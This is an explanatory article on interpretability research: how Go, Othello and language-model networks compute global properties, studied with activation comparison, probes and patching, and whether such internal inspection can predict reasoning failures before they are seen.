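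The team ran both boards through the network without search and compared the activations. Each of the roughly 40 layers has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 25 the activations were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed sharply across the whole board, not just near the ring. Wang and colleagues labeled the clearest two M4 and K15 and checked them on four pairs of boards.

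| Position | Edit | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, ring doomed | Two neighbouring stones change colour, which breaks the ring | Clear |
| Real game, ring doomed | One stone changes colour, which breaks the ring | Clear |
| Adapted from an adversary's game, ring safe | One stone moves by one point, which opens the ring | Visible but fainter |
| Same game, ring already broken | The latest move changes, which doesn't affect the ring | Nothing unusual |

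The last pair is a control. It suggests that the two channels respond to whether the ring is closed, rather than to just any small change on the board.

Wang and colleagues also compared nine versions of the network, taken from different points in KataGo's training, on the same board. The last two had trained on ring positions. On the board from the real game, the most recent version differed from the 2022 network in the same channels of layer 26, so training on rings had changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. A similar amount of ordinary training changed the activations much less.

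However, Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not be the root cause of the error, because the version trained on rings already differs noticeably from the 2022 network at about layer 16, and strongly from layer 21 onward.

M4 and K15 might also simply carry KataGo's estimate of who is winning. This estimate was very different for the boards with doomed rings than for their edited versions, so any channel that carried it would differ too, though probably less when the ring was safe anyway. The sign of the activations also depended on whose turn it was, as we would expect of an estimate made from the point of view of the player to move. If the channels do carry this estimate, the differences in their activations would result from the misjudgement and reveal little about its cause. Wang and colleagues compared activations but didn't change any, so their study can't show whether this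 explanation is right.

The team also already knew about the ring attack when it chose the boards, so the study diagnosed the failure rather than predicting it. The network has about 10,000 channels, and some of them will differ between almost any two boards. Without knowing about the attack, an inspector would have had no reason to compare a closed ring with a broken one.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

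Work on how Leela Zero handles ladders, which are diagonal chases across the board, went further by changing activations as well as comparing them. KataGo's input already marks stones that a ladder can capture, but Leela Zero receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so its network has to work ladders out.

In 2023 researchers made 50 pairs of boards. In each pair, the ladder's path was clear on one board and blocked on the other by a defending stone that would let the group escape. Leela Zero's network typically gave the attacker's next move in the ladder a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when it was blocked.

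The researchers then used activation patching, which means running a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. They ran the network on the clear board and inserted activations from the blocked one. Replacing a single channel in the first five layers changed only 1,805 numbers but produced 80% of the blocking stone's full effect, measured in log probability. The next most influential channel produced 16%. Information about whether something blocks the ladder therefore passes mostly through one channel.

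But this channel covers only one of the four diagonal directions in which a ladder can run, and the other directions seem to have similar channels of their own. It also responds to the blocking stone in almost the same way when the researchers move another stone so that there is no ladder. Other parts of the network must therefore recognise the ladder and combine that with the channel's information about the blocking stone.

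Four separate mechanisms are enough for ladders because ladders run in only four directions. A network that handled rings this way would need a separate mechanism for every combination of size, shape and contents. That would fit KataGo's record of learning one kind of ring and losing to the next, but the ladder study doesn't show whether KataGo works like this.

### Readable but unused

Probes can read information that a network doesn't use, as Balogh and Jelasity found in most of their chess networks. Patching addresses this weakness by changing the activations that carry the information without changing the input. If the output changes as it should, the network was using the information.

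Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a two-hop question, which asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is. Researchers found features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) that represented Texas and linked Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The answer would not have changed this way if the model had merely memorised "Austin" as the answer to the whole question.

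The model also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skipped the state. A single answer can therefore draw on both a two-step calculation and a shortcut, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

*MicroLens* (2026) shows that the effect of an intervention depends on where in the network it is made. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California at the word "Dallas" changed the state capital the model named from Austin to Sacramento. The same replacement at another place in the network left the answer as Austin, even though a probe could have read Texas there just as well.

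According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern isn't limited to one company's models. But these findings concern a question that the models answer correctly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. *ADAG* automates the grouping and labelling of features, which should reduce the time needed, but an inspector would still need to know which prompts to examine.

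### The second lookup comes too late

To learn about the composition gap, researchers have to examine questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hopping Too Late* with six models of 7 to 70 billion weights. They used incomplete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" and discarded any that a model could complete correctly with the song or the word "performer" removed.

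The researchers then took the activation at the word "Imagine" after each layer and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe something. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the activation contained information about him. When the models answered correctly, information about Lennon usually appeared at "Imagine" in the early layers. It reached the last word of the original prompt in the middle layers, and information about Yoko Ono appeared there in later layers.

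This order could make the second lookup fail. A transformer normally runs through its layers once, and each layer has its own weights. If Lennon appears only in a late layer, the layers that store his wife's name may already have run. This would also explain why a model might have to learn each fact twice.

Biran and colleagues tested this by "back-patching". They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the activation at an earlier layer, which gave the model a second chance to look up the next fact. The last column of the table shows how many wrong answers this could correct at the better of two positions in the prompt.

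| Model | Bridge readable (right / wrong answers) | Layer where it first appears (right / wrong) | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% |

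These figures are generous because an answer counted as repaired if any choice of layers worked. A model with 32 layers offers 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so a few repairs may be luck, especially when there are few plausible answers. Nobody knows in advance which pair will work, and Biran and colleagues say written reasoning would be far more effective in practice. Still, most of the successful repairs at the last word moved activity from upper layers into lower ones, as expected if the explanation is correct.

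The evidence on timing is weaker. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared three layers later on average when the answer was wrong. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, and Pythia 6.9B had the highest repair rate. So a late bridge can't explain all the repairs. Some probably worked because they gave the model more computation, which also helped in Greenblatt's tests when he added meaningless numbers after a question. If GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, as Subramani suspects, it gets a similar second pass on every question.

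The table also shows that in Llama 3 8B, the bridge was readable for 46% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. An inspector therefore could not have predicted a failure by checking whether the model had found Lennon.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

In longer chains, the steps can appear out of order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied the same reading method to questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions, they found nothing that contradicted the expected order. On four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last word at layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge appeared later, at layer 5.6, at the word where the chain starts.

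Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including some from the far end of the chain, and that later layers select among them. If so, a model could store every fact and still fail, either because the full question didn't trigger retrieval of one of them or because the later layers selected the wrong one. Such failures were common. Calculated from the paper's counts, Llama's composition gap is 41% for two-hop questions and 59% for both three-hop and four-hop questions.

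An answer that appears so early could also come from a direct association, like those Khandelwal and Pavlick found in some of their tasks. Either way, these answers were correct, so an inspector couldn't treat an answer that appears before its bridge as a sign of failure.

### One board, many local rules

Networks trained on the board game Othello offer the most detailed view of how a network builds a global property from parts. Players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs change colour, so a network given only a list of moves has to combine many of them to determine what is on the board.

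In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. This rose to only 0.02% when they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, so the network hadn't simply memorised games. A probe could read the contents of a square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

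Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, which shows that the network's moves depended on its internal representation of the board. With the intervention, the average was even lower, at 0.06, on boards that no legal game could produce.

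These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Training linear probes to predict ownership instead of color raised their accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

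An unsuccessful probe is weak evidence that a network is missing something. David Wu expects a strong Go network to track how many realistic moves a capture would take, which can differ from the literal number of liberties. A probe for literal liberties might therefore do badly even on a network that handled rings perfectly.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't always finish working out the state of the board before it chooses a move. From about the middle of the game, it often worked out the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Near the end, most squares are full and more of the empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in late positions, which suggests that it uses more than one method at once.

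In 2024 another group examined how the network computes the state of the board, and found many rules that each cover a small area. For example, one unit responds when a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network towards classifying B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and other units then correct it in later layers.

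The group also studied how the network computes which moves are legal. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that make some move legal. For 75% of them, the group found a unit in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detects either that arrangement alone or, more often, a set of arrangements, including that one, that allow the same move. Switching off one such unit lowered the probability of the move by only 1.5% on average. The researchers' best guess was that the network is a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them.

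The two accounts are compatible, because the network can have an internal board that its moves depend on and still fill in that board with local rules. It may have too few layers to do otherwise. A person would update the board after every move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, up to 60, and this one has eight.

A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that a network has a general rule. The Othello network's internal representation of the board controls its moves in nearly all the positions tested, but it could still be wrong in positions that the local rules don't cover. Li and colleagues used 1,000 positions for each of their two tests, which is too few to reliably find a failure that occurs in one position in several thousand.

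### A warning before the error

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to use a network's internals to predict which answers would be wrong. In one of their five tasks, a model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits, which requires combining the results of two comparisons.

Their most successful method uses a mechanism that researchers have already identified in the model on ordinary questions. For a new question, the method takes the activations that carry the mechanism's intermediate result and inserts them while the model processes several ordinary questions. If the model then tends to give the same answer it gave to the new question, that answer probably came through the usual mechanism, and the method predicts that it is right.

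Huang and colleagues tested this on questions altered in ways that shouldn't matter but made the models less accurate, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The new method's average score was 13.84% better than that of earlier methods. But it needs a known mechanism and a set of questions already marked, so it can only show where that mechanism stops working.

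The method might therefore miss the ring. If Wu is right about double counting, KataGo counts a ring's liberties with the same mechanism it uses for an ordinary chain. That mechanism would be running normally, so the method would predict a correct judgement. It would be more likely to flag a problem if KataGo used a different mechanism for rings.

None of these studies predicted a failure to combine parts before anyone had seen it, but the work on Leela Zero did predict a smaller flaw. The network stores its estimate of whether to pass mainly along the top edge of its internal grid. The researchers could see from the weights that strong activity in the third row from the bottom would also affect this estimate. They predicted that a position with good moves in that row would make the network more likely to pass than the same position turned another way, although orientation makes no difference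 in Go. They built such a position, and the probability of passing was two to three times as high as in the other orientations.

An inspector could look for other faults in the same way, by finding an approximation in the weights and working out an input that should make it fail. Leela Zero's leak was easy to find because it arises in the last few operations before the output, where the researchers could read the weights directly. KataGo evaluates a ring over many layers, and the comparison of activations hasn't yet shown what those layers compute.
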